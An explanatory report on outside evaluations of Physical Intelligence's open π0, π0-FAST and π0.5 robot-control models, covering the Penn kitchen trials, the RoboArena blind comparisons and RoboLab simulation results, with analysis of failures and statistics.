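# Independent evaluations of Physical Intelligence's open π0 robot models

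## What Physical Intelligence released and what it claimed

π0 (pi-zero) is a neural network that controls robots. Its developer, the company Physical Intelligence, announced it in October 2024. On 4 February 2025 the company published the weights, the learned numbers that make up the network, in a public repository called openpi, together with a variant named π0-FAST. A successor, π0.5, joined them in September 2025. Anyone with a suitable robot can download these models, run them and train them further. University labs, competition organisers, a factory and individual users have done so on their own robots and in simulation, and their results are the main outside evidence on how well the models work.

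### How the models move a robot

π0 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces the approach to RT-2, a model that Google announced in July 2023 after training a language model that could also read images to generate robot actions directly. Robot recordings are scarce next to text and pictures, and a VLA starts from a network that has already learned from web data what a spoon or a drawer looks like. For π0, as Physical Intelligence described in *π0* (2024), the starting point was a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The company then trained it on public robot datasets and on its own recordings of robots folding clothes, clearing tables, routing cables and so on.

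Many of the outside tests use a standard research setup called DROID, which has a Franka robot arm with a gripper, a camera at the side and a camera on the wrist. A consortium of robotics researchers spent two years recording a public dataset on this setup, also called DROID. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) describes one control step on DROID. The model receives an image from each camera, the instruction (say, "put the marker in the cup") and the current position of the arm. It returns an action chunk, a short run of future commands. On DROID a chunk holds 15 commands and covers one second, and each command sets a speed for every joint and a position for the gripper. The robot carries out the first 8 commands, or all 15, before the model receives new images, so if a cup tips over mid-chunk, the robot can respond only in the next chunk.

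π0 produces its chunks by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion methods behind image generators. In training, the network sees a recorded chunk blended with random noise and learns to predict the difference between the two. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a later paper from the company, gives the quantity to minimise as ‖ω − a − f‖², where a is the recorded chunk, ω is the noise and f is the network's output for the blend. When the robot runs, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in about ten steps, which leaves a smooth chunk. A comparatively small add-on of 300 million parameters, the "action expert", does this work.

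π0-FAST writes its movements as tokens, one after another, the way a language model writes text. Earlier VLAs did this too, but crudely: they assigned every joint at every instant to one of 256 bins, which takes 105 tokens for a one-second DROID chunk. A smooth movement barely changes from one instant to the next, so a network can do well in training by repeating its last token, and it learns little. The FAST method compresses the movement first. A discrete cosine transform, the operation behind JPEG images, rewrites each joint's motion as a sum of slow and fast waves. Rounding then sets most of the small terms to zero, and byte-pair encoding, a compression method common in language models, packs the rest into tokens. The DROID chunk shrinks to 29 tokens on average, and software reverses the steps to recover the commands.

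The token version is much slower to run because each one-second chunk typically needs 30 to 60 tokens, and each token requires a pass through the full language model. On an NVIDIA 4090 graphics card, Pertsch and colleagues measured about 100 milliseconds per chunk for flow matching and about 750 for FAST. In its release post, the company put the difference at four to five times. Pertsch and colleagues did not find that the delay hurt performance on tasks where the robot's base stays still.

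But the token version follows instructions better. In the company's DROID tests, the flow-matching π0 often ignored the instruction. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* attributes this to the action expert, which starts from random weights and, during training, sends error signals back into the language model that damage what it had learned. In one example, the operators told the robot to put a spoon in the bin, and π0 picked up a piece of trash instead. The remedy is to block those signals and train the language model on FAST tokens, while the fast action expert still produces the movements at run time. Physical Intelligence calls this method knowledge insulation and used it for π0.5. According to the paper, instruction following remains "far from perfect", probably because correlations in the training data still let the model ignore the instruction.

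### What openpi contains

The repository holds two kinds of checkpoints, or saved sets of model weights. Base models are meant for fine-tuning, which is further training on demonstrations that a person records by steering the user's own robot through the task. The other checkpoints have already been fine-tuned for a particular platform, and users can run them as downloaded. The descriptions below follow Physical Intelligence's *openpi*.

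| Checkpoint | Platform | What the company says it is for |
|---|---|---|
| π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 (base) | Any, after fine-tuning | Starting points, pre-trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data |
| π0-FAST-DROID | DROID | A wide range of simple table-top tasks in new scenes |
| π0-DROID | DROID | Faster, but may follow instructions less well |
| π0.5-DROID | DROID | Fast, with good instruction following |
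| π0-ALOHA (three versions) | ALOHA, a low-cost two-armed robot | Folding towels, unpacking a food container, uncapping a pen |
| π0.5-LIBERO | LIBERO, a simulated benchmark | Benchmark tasks |

Running a model takes a graphics card with more than 8 gigabytes of memory. Full fine-tuning takes more than 70 gigabytes, though a lighter method takes about 22.5. The π0.5 that the company announced first wrote out the next step in words ("pick up the pillow") and then moved. For the public π0.5, openpi supports only the flow-matching part, which produces the movements.

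As of December 2026, π0.5 still appears to be the newest Physical Intelligence model with public weights. The company has since announced stronger models, including π\*0.6 in November 2025 and π0.7 in April 2026, but in late October 2026 the list of posts on its website included only one announcement of open weights, from February 2025. Customers reach the latest models through a hosted service announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which links only π0 and π0.5 to openpi. *OpenPIE-0.6*, an independent attempt to rebuild π0.6, also lists the original's weights as "not released". Tests of the open models therefore describe the company's technology as of 2025.

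### Two claims that outsiders can test

In the release post, Physical Intelligence (2025) called π0-FAST-DROID and π0-DROID the first models able to follow instructions successfully in entirely new environments on DROID robots. They are supposed to do so without further training for the room, the objects or the task. The company's other testable claim was that 1 to 20 hours of data had been enough to fine-tune π0 to a variety of tasks in its own experiments. It expected fine-tuning to be the main use of openpi.

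Both claims are loosely worded. The company did not tie "successfully" or "sufficient" to a success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task. It referred readers to its October 2024 post for the hours of data, but that post shows fine-tuned robots folding laundry, clearing tables and assembling boxes without giving the hours for any of these tasks. The release post adds one example from a collaborator, Moo Jin Kim, who fine-tuned π0 to scoop trail mix with an ALOHA robot.

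The company called the release "an experiment" and warned that "π0 may or may not work for you". It had developed π0 for its own robots, which differ from ALOHA and DROID, and it did not expect every attempt at adaptation to succeed. It also warned that the ready-to-run checkpoints might not work on a user's setup because they were trained on fairly small datasets, and that the ALOHA checkpoints might be quite sensitive to how the robot is arranged. It was more confident about the DROID checkpoint, which it had found to generalise "quite broadly in practice".

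*DROID Policies in openpi*, the company's instructions for running the models on the DROID setup, reports that π0.5-DROID managed simple pick-and-place tasks across a wide range of rooms, camera positions and lighting. The company also says that the model "will fail on more complex manipulation tasks" and advises users who get poor results to rearrange the scene to make the task easier. It describes a delay of half a second to a second per chunk of actions as normal.

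These caveats are broad enough that a single failure on an outside user's robot would not contradict what the company wrote, but frequent failures at simple table-top tasks across many ordinary DROID setups would.

### The company's own DROID tests

The evidence for the DROID claim comes from Pertsch and colleagues, who trained on the 75,000 episodes that the dataset marks as successful and removed the moments when the robot stood idle. Each episode has two side-camera views and three differently worded instructions, and they chose among these at random during training. The resulting model does not depend on one camera position, so a user can move the side camera without calibrating it.

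They then tested the model in scenes absent from the training data, with new backgrounds, objects, camera angles and table heights. To their knowledge nobody had done this before with a model trained on DROID; earlier work had always added training data for the test scene. Each model got 44 trials, a trial being one attempt at one task. The text counts 16 tasks and the accompanying table lists 17, most of them with two trials each. They are short household and office jobs:

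- putting a carrot in a bowl, a plate in a dish rack or a marker in a cup
- closing a drawer, or putting a stapler in it
- wiping a table and cleaning a whiteboard
- moving a toy-sized scene around by colour, as in "put the black sponge in the blue bowl"

The scores measure progress through a task. For example, a trial earns one point for picking up the correct object and another for placing it in the correct container, so a robot that always picked up the right object but then dropped it would get half the points without ever completing the task.

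In this paper's charts, the token version outperformed the flow-matching π0 on DROID, and the authors attributed the difference to π0 ignoring instructions. The company's later results on the same tasks reversed that order. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* reports scores of 0.49 for π0, 0.45 for π0-FAST and 0.55 for the new recipe, each plus or minus 0.09. All three ranges overlap, so the scores cannot show which model is best, and outside researchers later found that this test procedure ranks models poorly. The company had retrained the older models on its own data mixture for that paper, so the figures may not match the openpi checkpoints exactly. They are still the best numerical guide to what the company saw on DROID, which was roughly half of the available points on simple tasks.

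The company also sent the model to collaborators at Berkeley, Stanford and the University of Washington. Physical Intelligence reported that the model could perform simple manipulation tasks "in all tested environments out of the box". The paper's examples include picking and placing objects, opening and closing cupboards and turning on taps. The authors published videos of successes and failures, but nobody measured success rates in these runs. Some of the authors were at Berkeley or Stanford, so the runs were not independent.

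Physical Intelligence wrote that failed trials still "show sensible behavior," with the arm approaching the handle of a microwave or dishwasher but not managing to open the door. A robot that reaches for the right handle has connected the instruction to the scene, even if it can't complete the task. But the company was judging its own system, and the trial is still a failure for a user who wants the door open.

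The release post also included videos from other places, including the University of Montreal and KAIST in South Korea. It thanked the people who had prepared them, including members of a University of Pennsylvania lab that also ran its own trials. The videos show that the DROID checkpoints can work in rooms far from the company's offices. But they are a selection, without a count of total attempts, so the release did not establish how often the models work.

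### Why the laundry videos are not evidence about DROID

Physical Intelligence is best known for videos of robots emptying a dryer and folding the clothes into a stack. The company used its own robots, either a mobile robot or a fixed pair of arms, and fine-tuned π0 for the job on high-quality laundry data. The DROID checkpoints have different weights, tuned on a different dataset for a single arm.

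In Physical Intelligence's October 2024 tests, π0 averaged between 0.75 and 1.0 on five tasks, such as folding shirts and bagging groceries, without fine-tuning for them. These tests also used types of robots that π0 had trained on. According to Pertsch and colleagues, public datasets, including DROID, made up only 9.1% of the training mixture, and the rest was the company's own data. The scores near 0.5 on DROID come from different tasks with different scoring rules, so the size of the drop means little, but they are the relevant scores for someone using a DROID arm in an unfamiliar room.

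π0.5 raises the same problem in a new form. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) shows it tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were absent from its training data, which is a real test of new surroundings. The robots were again the company's own mobile machines, and the training data included about 400 hours recorded on the same robots. In that post the company described what π0-FAST had achieved on DROID more modestly than in the release, as generalisation to new environments "for relatively simple skills like moving individual objects".

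The laundry videos are relevant to the fine-tuning claim because they show that π0 can learn a long and difficult task from good data on a robot it was already trained on. But most outsiders who fine-tune it use a robot that is new to the model.

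## The University of Pennsylvania's informal trials of π0-FAST-DROID

In 2025, five researchers at the GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), published *Evaluating π0 in the Wild*, an account of more than 300 trials of π0-FAST-DROID. They ran the model as downloaded, on a DROID setup in a kitchen the model had not seen before. The paper reports scores, success rates and a long list of failures, whereas Physical Intelligence had published only videos from its own trials on other campuses.

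### How the team ran the trials

The team used "vibe-checking", a method borrowed from people who judge chatbots by chatting with them. The testers made up tasks as they went along, moved the cameras, rearranged the objects and looked for cases that might make the model fail. The kitchen had full-size drawers, cabinets and appliances, and the testers used more than 50 objects, mostly everyday items.

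Setup was easy. The team did not calibrate the cameras or tune anything for the room, and the model worked from small colour images (224 by 224 pixels) with no depth data.

Wang, Leonard and colleagues scored each trial from 0 to 100, according to their poster, *Evaluating pi0 in the Wild*. They knew which model they were scoring and ran no second model for comparison. They wrote that they did the tests out of curiosity and that the results are not a comprehensive evaluation. Improvised testing is a good way to find failures, but the average scores depend on what the testers happened to try. More trials with the coffee machine, for example, would have lowered the averages.

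The team also had ties to Physical Intelligence, so the trials were not fully independent of the developer. The team was an early tester of π0, and the company thanked three of the five authors, along with three colleagues who had helped them set up the model, for demo videos of openpi. Karl Pertsch, a Physical Intelligence researcher and lead author of the FAST paper, commented on an early draft. Pertsch and four of the Penn authors also worked together on *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), a blind comparison of robot models across several institutions. Wang, the first author and a master's student at the time, interned at a different robotics company, Dyna Robotics, in the summer of 2025. Despite its ties to Physical Intelligence, the team published many scores of zero.

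### Scores by type of task

Average progress over all trials was 42.3%, close to the 0.45 that Physical Intelligence reported for π0-FAST in its own DROID tests, although the tasks and scoring differed. The team did not give an overall success rate, but GRASP Lab's figures by category show that progress and success can differ widely.

| Category | Average progress | Success rate | Examples (progress unless marked) |
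|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-and-place | 38.4% | 24% | Small objects 90%, large black cube 35% |
| Pouring | 52.3% | 24% | Coffee beans into a bowl 63%, water from a teapot 0% |
| Drawers, doors and lids | 37.8% | 28.5% | Closing a drawer 75%, opening a cabinet 14% |
| Fabric and newspaper | 47.0% | 19.4% | Folding a cloth diagonally 63%, "hamburger" style 0% |
| YCB objects (a standard set of household items) | 53.5% | 24% | Can into the red tray 58.3% success, red box into the purple box 0% success |
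| Interaction with people | 53.5% | 24% | Handing over a toy pineapple 62.5%, shaking hands 0% |
| Coffee machines | 8.0% | Not given | Closing the capsule lid 50%, inserting a capsule 0% |

Folding has the widest gap between average progress and success rate among the categories whose figures are not in doubt. The average trial got almost halfway through the task, but fewer than one in five trials completed it.

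Some of the figures are doubtful. The YCB tests and the tests with people have identical progress and success figures, which looks like a copying error, and four of the seven categories have a success rate of exactly 24%. "Place the can into the tray" has a 30% success rate in the main text and 0% in the appendix. The team also reports three trials for each YCB task, which cannot produce a rate of 58.3%. That rate would fit 7 successes in 12, so the team may have pooled several arrangements of the objects. The broad pattern of partial progress and infrequent success does not depend on any one of these numbers, but small differences between categories mean little.

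### What worked

The team was "largely impressed". The robot picked up a transparent plastic bottle and lowered it into a cup, which is hard for older systems that must first reconstruct an object's shape in three dimensions. It found a yellow toy fish on top of a colourful board game. People walking in view of the side camera did not disrupt it, and it could recover after a failed attempt. In one trial it pulled a drawer several times until it was fully open.

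The robot also did the steps of a task in a sensible order without any memory of earlier steps. It reached for an object, grasped it, carried it, let go and returned to its starting position. The authors warned against reading this as an understanding of the task. In short tasks, the current image is often enough to determine the next step. For example, if the gripper is holding a block above a bowl, the next step is to let go.

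The videos of these successes are a poor guide to how often the robot succeeds. The authors call the six main clips "cherry-picked", and their appendix shows that some are unrepresentative. In one clip, the robot puts the fish neatly into a purple box, but the appendix lists the fish among the targets that averaged only 25% progress. In another, the robot clears all the toys into a basket, a type of task that averaged 42%.

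More seriously, the caption of the pouring clip conflicts with the appendix. The caption describes the robot pouring real water from a silver cup into a pink bowl, but the appendix records the same task as "no liquid", with 70% progress. According to the appendix, the model can pour from toy, empty or light containers but fails with real liquid. The clip is therefore weak evidence that the robot can pour water.

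### Freezing in mid-task

In one common failure, the arm stopped partway through a task and stayed still until a person stepped in. It froze while carrying a pineapple to someone's hand and after grasping a drawer handle.

The Penn team suggested that the model sometimes cannot interpret the instruction. Its language component, PaliGemma, is small, and the team included an example of PaliGemma answering a question about an image badly. That example does not show that a language failure stopped the arm.

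In a more detailed explanation, they argued that the model chooses each movement from the current images alone, with no memory of earlier ones, and that most training frames with a hand on a handle show no movement. The most likely next action is therefore to stay still. Once the arm stays still, the next images look almost the same and lead to the same choice.

The Penn team asked Physical Intelligence for a remedy, and its staff suggested adding some randomness, so that the software sometimes takes a less likely token instead of always the most likely one. This might start the arm pulling. A setting called temperature controls how often it happens. Pertsch and colleagues had already used a temperature of 0.7 on the company's two-armed robots, because some recordings began with the robot hovering in place and the trained model tended to do the same. In their DROID tests, they always took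 the most likely token. The Penn team reported no trials with the randomness turned on.

The company has also changed how openpi handles idle frames. The FAST paper describes a simple filter that removed moments when every command was zero. In September 2025 the company made a stricter filter the default for training on the DROID dataset. According to openpi's *make new droid idle filter default*, the new filter keeps only stretches of recording with at most 7 idle frames in a row. DROID robots usually carry out the first 8 commands of each chunk, so a model trained this way should not learn chunks in which all 8 keep the arm still. The filter also drops any moving stretch shorter than 16 frames, or about a second.

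The stated purpose of the filter is to keep models from getting stuck, so the company evidently regarded idle frames as a cause of freezing, which supports the Penn team's explanation. But the company's openpi guide, *Training on DROID*, states that the company used the same filter for all its DROID models. If that includes π0-FAST-DROID, most of the idle frames that the Penn team blamed were never in that model's training data. The FAST paper mentions only the simpler filter, which is hard to reconcile with the guide. The guide also says that filtering improves performance significantly, but gives no figures. In any case, a training filter cannot change a checkpoint that someone has already downloaded.

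The team also found a software fault. Each DROID command consists of eight numbers, seven for the joints and one for the gripper. Sometimes the model's tokens decoded into a list whose length was not a multiple of eight, such as 79, and openpi then sent the robot a command not to move. According to GRASP Lab, the robot quickly recovered when the software queried the model again. The fault therefore explains a brief pause better than a freeze that lasts until someone intervenes.

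These explanations are all based on how the model works. The team did not test them, for instance by comparing how often the model froze with and without randomness, or after training on differently filtered data.

### Height, collisions and force

The robot often misjudged height. When the testers told it to put a plastic bottle into a pink bowl, it did not lift the bottle high enough and pushed against the bowl every time. Adding instructions to lift the bottle higher, by 10 centimetres in one version, did not help. The robot had similar trouble with unfamiliar appliances, and its arm hit the top of the coffee machine while reaching for the cup underneath.

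The authors blamed the lack of any exact measure of distance and suggested adding a depth camera or software that plans a path around obstacles, but they did not try either in these trials. Three of them later contributed to a system of that kind. *TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that this system had a higher average success rate than the newer π0.5-DROID. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of measuring depth.

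The robot also has no sense of touch, and it sometimes gripped a heavy bottle too weakly and a human finger too hard. The authors warned that it would occasionally hit or grab a user's hand because the setup had no safety limits, which could injure someone. The scores did not necessarily reflect this danger. "Touch the index finger of the outstretched hand" averaged 76.7% progress, the highest among the tasks with people, even though the authors used it as their example of excessive force.

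### Sensitivity to wording

Small changes in an instruction could decide whether the robot did anything useful. When told "Close the toilet", the arm wandered and never closed the toy toilet, but it succeeded every time when told "Close the white lid of the toilet". The team did not say how many trials it used to calculate these success rates of 0% and 100%. It also found that typing errors and vague phrasing could make the robot freeze, and it advised users to name a simple action and an object.

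*Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026), a later study, supports the general finding with much larger samples. It tested versions of π0 and π0.5 in simulation, with 50 or more trials for most phrasings. π0.5 turned on a stove in 100% of trials when told to "switch on the stove" and in 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". These were different checkpoints from the one tested at Penn, so the effect sizes may not carry over.

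The advice on wording may not carry over either. At Penn, the robot could not follow brand names, so the testers described objects by colour instead. But in one simulated task, Watts and Cui found that "pepsi" worked better than "soda" by 39 percentage points. Adding "purple" to an instruction about an eggplant raised success by 61 points in one task and lowered it by 30 in another. Users may have to try several phrasings for each task, so using the model "out of the box" may be less convenient than it sounds.

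The Penn team also tested meaningless instructions. Given a long string of random letters, the robot picked up marker pens, and given "xxx", it repeatedly reached for blocks. Marker pens make up 16.67% of the objects in the DROID dataset, and the team suggested that the model defaults to the most common objects in that data. If so, the robot may sometimes pick up a pen when told to without having followed the instruction. This could account for some of the 90% average progress on small objects, which included pens.

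### Covered cameras and hidden objects

To find out which images the model depends on, the team covered the cameras while the robot tried to put a pink object into a bowl. GRASP Lab ran four trials for each condition:

| Condition | Successes |
|---|---|
| Both cameras clear | 4 of 4 |
| Side camera covered partway through | 2 of 4 |
| Wrist camera covered throughout | 0 of 4 |
| Both covered at first, then uncovered | 3 of 4 |

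The authors concluded that the model relies heavily on the wrist camera, but four trials are very few. If the robot's true success rate with the wrist camera covered were 60%, it would still fail four trials in a row about 2.6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). By the usual statistical convention (a 95% confidence interval), 60% is about the highest true success rate consistent with four failures. Similarly, four successes out of four are consistent with a true rate as low as 40%.

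Covering the wrist camera probably did reduce the robot's success. All four successes in the eight wrist-camera trials came with the camera uncovered, and the chance of that would be 1 in 70 if covering it made no difference. The evidence for the side camera is much weaker. Successes fell from four to two when it was covered, but chance alone would produce a split like that about one time in five. The comparison between the cameras was also unfair, because the testers covered the wrist camera for the whole trial but did not cover the side camera until partway through, when the arm may already have been close to the object.

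The team ran more trials, 12 per condition, when it hid the toy pineapple. The robot picked it up in 67% of trials when it was in one of three boxes, 25% when it was in a drawer and 0% when it was under a cloth. With only 12 trials, the true success rate for the cloth could still be as high as about 26%, but the failures fit the team's observation that the robot did not search effectively. In a follow-up from the same group, *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025), Hu, Wang and colleagues trained a separate model to look for the object and handed control to π0 only for the grasp.

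### A "major leap" at 20 to 50%

The Penn evaluators judged that 20 to 50% success on simple tasks, straight after download, "marks a major leap forward". They wrote that for about 50 years nobody could download another group's controller, put it on their own robot and expect it to do even simple things. The upper end of their range is generous, because no category in their appendix had a success rate above 28.5%, although some individual tasks did much better.

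The Penn trials support Physical Intelligence's out-of-the-box claim only in the sense that the robot will manage some simple tasks in an unfamiliar kitchen. Users can't count on it to succeed, because about three in four pick-and-place trials failed. This is consistent with the company's own description of the model as "far from perfect". The failure rate is a rough figure from one kitchen, and the testers chose the tasks partly to make the model fail.

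## Blind comparisons and simulation tests of the released checkpoints

The Penn testers knew which model they were running and had no second model to compare it with. RoboArena, a system for comparing robot models across many laboratories, avoids both problems. Atreya and colleagues, from seven universities and the chipmaker NVIDIA, ran it on DROID robots in 2025.

### How a comparison works

A central server picks two models at random and gives the tester only the network addresses of the computers that run them, so the tester does not know which models they are. The tester sets up any scene, for example by moving the robot to another table and laying out new objects, and writes an instruction. The robot attempts the task first under model A and then under model B, each time until it finishes or runs out of time. The tester must closely restore the scene between the two attempts but can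 change everything before the next comparison, so laboratories do not have to reproduce each other's scenes.

After both attempts, the tester gives each model a progress score from 0 to 100, states which one did better and writes down why. In 11% of comparisons, the preference did not match the scores. In one, both models put a cup on the table and earned equal scores, but the tester preferred the one that did not keep grabbing the cup afterward.

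The blinding may be imperfect. π0-FAST-DROID takes longer to compute each chunk of movement than the flow-matching models do, so an experienced tester might guess which kind is running.

### From preferences to a ranking

The basic ranking method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each robot model an ability θ. The chance that A beats B is the logistic function of the gap between their abilities:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

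Two models with equal ability scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The stronger model's chance rises to 73% if the gap between their scores is 1, and to 88% if it is 2. A computer searches for the scores that make the recorded preferences most likely. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so we can't tell from the ranking whether the best model completes 90% of its tasks or 9%.

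This formula also treats every comparison as if it took place under the same conditions. If a task is so hard that both models fail, or so easy that both succeed, the preference says little about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore added hidden task types, numbered t:

P(A beats B) = Σ νt · σ(θA + ψA,t − τt) · [1 − σ(θB + ψB,t − τt)]

Here σ is the logistic function, νt is the share of comparisons of type t, τt is the difficulty of that type, and ψ is a bonus or penalty for a particular model on that type. Each term is the chance that A completes the task and B does not. If A has a 90% chance on an easy type and B has 60%, the product is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. If the chances on a hard type are 5% and 1%, the product is about 5%. The software infers the types from the preferences, without labels. With the default of 60 types and seven models, it estimates about 550 numbers, nearly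 as many as there were comparisons, so it penalises large abilities and bonuses to keep them from fitting noise.

The method can still put models in the wrong order. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) object in *AnyRank* that RoboArena's approach offers no statistical guarantee and can have high error rates in practice. The 2025 test had 612 comparisons across 21 pairs of models, or about 29 per pair. If two models were equally good, one or the other would still win at least 18 of 29 comparisons about a quarter of the time by luck. The formula reduces this problem by pooling information across pairs, but adjacent models in the ranking could still easily swap places.

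### First place in 2025

π0-FAST-DROID ranked first of seven models. To check the ranking, the testers also ran the other five models on the same task after each comparison. That made 612 trials per model and 4,284 in all, and the average progress scores from these trials served as the reference ranking.

Atreya and colleagues included every public model known to work on DROID robots in new surroundings. All seven started either from π0 or directly from PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0, so π0-FAST-DROID ranked first among closely related models. Its ranking suggests that Physical Intelligence's robot data helped, since the models trained directly from PaliGemma were not trained on it. But Atreya and colleagues concluded that "substantial work remains" before such models are reliable. All seven did better at moving, pushing and knocking over objects than at using tools or handling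 cloth.

RoboArena also ranked the token-generating models above the flow-matching ones, including π0's flow-matching version. The FAST paper had found the same order, but the company's later test on the same tasks found the reverse. RoboArena is better evidence because it had 612 trials per model instead of 44.

Atreya and colleagues also tested the FAST paper's procedure, with its 17 tasks and 44 trials per model. It matched the reference ranking less closely than RoboArena did, which they attribute to the small number of tasks and rooms. However, the test somewhat favours RoboArena, because the reference ranking used the same testers and tasks, and two of every seven reference trials came from RoboArena's own comparisons.

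RoboArena's results are not independent of Physical Intelligence. Karl Pertsch, one of RoboArena's three core contributors, led the FAST work, and π0 co-authors Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine advised on the project. Several of the Penn testers also took part in RoboArena, so it is not a fully separate check on their findings. Blind testing makes it harder for these ties to affect individual scores, but they could still affect which models enter and how the ranking works.

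### A profile written by a language model

RoboArena also produces a written profile of each model. OpenAI's o3 language model wrote the π0-FAST-DROID profile from the testers' preferences and comments and another AI model's descriptions of the scenes. RoboArena compares the profile's claims about strong and weak task categories with the recorded win rates and finds support for most of them.

The profile reports many of the failures on the Penn list. According to the profile, the arm often freezes after one failed attempt, struggles with precise alignment and follows multi-step instructions inconsistently. When told to place a carrot and then fold a towel, the robot never folded the towel. The profile also reports that the robot sometimes carries an object to the right place but does not let go, a failure not on the Penn list.

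The profile lists cloth among the model's strengths, although at Penn the robot completed fewer than one in five folding and fabric tasks. The profile compares the model with rivals that often only poked at the fabric, and the model can beat them while failing most of the time. Drawers and doors had the highest success rate of any category at Penn, 28.5%, but the profile lists them as a weakness because rival models did better.

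The evidence behind the disagreement about typing errors is limited. Penn found that such errors could make the robot freeze, while according to the profile, the model copes with minor ones. The profile's example is a single instruction in which a tester typed "non-read" instead of "non-red".

The profile's descriptions of individual episodes are more useful than its general statements, some of which should be read with caution. For example, it opens by saying that the model "rarely idles" but later lists frequent freezing as a weakness.

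### The leaderboard in 2026

RoboArena continued as a public leaderboard, and newer models overtook those ranked in 2025. According to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*, the top three in early June 2026 were Spirit v1.6, from the Chinese startup Spirit AI, with 1,924 points, NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy with 1,881, and NVIDIA's DreamZero with 1,763. Neither π0.5-DROID nor any other Physical Intelligence model was among them. If the points follow the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds, testers would prefer Spirit v1.6 to Cosmos3-Nano-Policy in about 56% of comparisons.

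That order was provisional. *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking* (Feng, 2026) reported that Spirit AI had announced its own first place. Later that month, *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* (Pertsch, 2026) said that the maintainers had seen "some evidence of benchmark manipulation" in the preceding weeks and had taken steps to protect the ranking. According to the blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams volunteered as testers but often did not finish the comparisons the server assigned them. This can bias a ranking if testers abandon comparisons that are going badly for a model they favour.

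Teams have a reason to volunteer for RoboArena because each comparison they run earns a credit towards a test of their own model. Atreya and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they had not studied how well the system would withstand dishonest testers. The leaderboard now marks models with few comparisons, which in June included Spirit's. The mark warns of a small sample and does not imply misconduct.

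### RoboLab's simulated tasks

Simulation avoids some of these problems because it can repeat the same starting scene exactly for every model and use a fixed rule to decide whether the task is complete. NVIDIA's RoboLab does this for models trained on DROID data, with 120 tasks, mostly pick-and-place, and usually ten attempts at each.

π0.5 completed 28.0% of its 1,200 attempts, π0-FAST 15.5% and π0 5.0%. The table gives these results as of early December 2026, with several rivals for comparison.

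| Model | All tasks | Simple | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | 86.0% | 86.8% | 87.7% | 79.1% |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy (NVIDIA) | 36.8% | 40.6% | 35.4% | 25.3% |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | 29.7% | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| DreamZero (NVIDIA) | 25.7% | 26.1% | 30.0% | 14.1% |
| π0-FAST | 15.5% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 2.9% |
| GR00T N1.6 (NVIDIA) | 7.2% | 8.8% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| π0 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 3.6% | 0.0% |

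The three Physical Intelligence models rank in the order that openpi's descriptions of the DROID checkpoints suggest, and the gaps are much too large to be due to chance. The company's own DROID scores had been too close together to rank them. π0.5's advantage over π0-FAST is largest on tasks that depend on an object's colour, kind or size (23.8% against 8.8%) and on tasks such as stacking or turning objects (21.8% against 6.4%). π0.5 still failed about seven in ten of the simple tasks.

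NVIDIA builds competing models, and in June 2026 its own staff ran all the tests. Its GR00T N1.6 scored below π0-FAST, so the results don't look like simple favouritism. But a developer that runs the benchmark can learn from it while building its next model. Outside teams have since submitted models, and NVIDIA has paused submissions while it revises the process.

π0.5 has lost ground quickly. In June it was second on RoboLab, and *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* remarked on the "staying power" of older robot models, which it credited largely to π0.5's training data. By December fourteen systems had higher scores, although one of them, at 28.2%, was in effect level with it. The leader, AMP1, is an "agentic" system built around a language model, and it also uses depth images, which π0.5 does not.

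General-purpose language models have also moved ahead of π0 in a wider comparison. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the robot-model evaluation company Playground, combines several benchmarks into one rating. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led that rating in November 2026, with odds of about 100 to 1 of outscoring π0 on the same benchmark. It is far from a practical replacement. On the hardest tasks in one set of real-robot tests, the top language model finished one in ten, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task.

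### Do simulated results carry over to real robots?

NVIDIA reports that RoboLab's ranking correlates strongly with RoboArena's. *RoboWorld* (2026) found a similarly strong correlation using a different kind of simulator, a neural network that predicts the next camera image after each movement. Each simulation started from the opening images of a real RoboArena trial, the robot models acted inside the predicted scenes, and the language model GPT-4o scored the results. Across eight robot models, these scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard, out of a maximum of 1.

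Such correlations support the ranking of the models but are much weaker evidence of how often any of them succeeds. A simulator that made every task twice as hard could still rank the models correctly. π0.5's 28.0% therefore does not predict how often it would succeed in a user's kitchen. Simulated success is also weak evidence about problems that depend on real contact, such as Penn's heavy bottle slipping from a weak grip or the gripper squeezing a tester's finger.

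### Changing one condition at a time

Simulation is most useful for finding out what a model depends on, because a researcher can move a camera without changing anything else. That is hard to do on real robots, and Atreya and colleagues list this difficulty as a limitation of RoboArena.

openpi includes a π0.5 checkpoint fine-tuned for LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best recent models complete more than 98% of LIBERO's standard tasks. The π0.5 checkpoint's success rate falls to about 77% when the cameras change, so the standard score partly reflects familiar viewpoints. *MESA* also describes success on the altered versions of LIBERO as near zero for all current models, which is too sweeping given the 77%.

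The wording of an instruction can matter more than the camera, as Watts and Cui's stove example showed. This can go unnoticed when a model scores well on fixed instructions, because a model that has learned which task belongs to which scene hardly needs the instruction.

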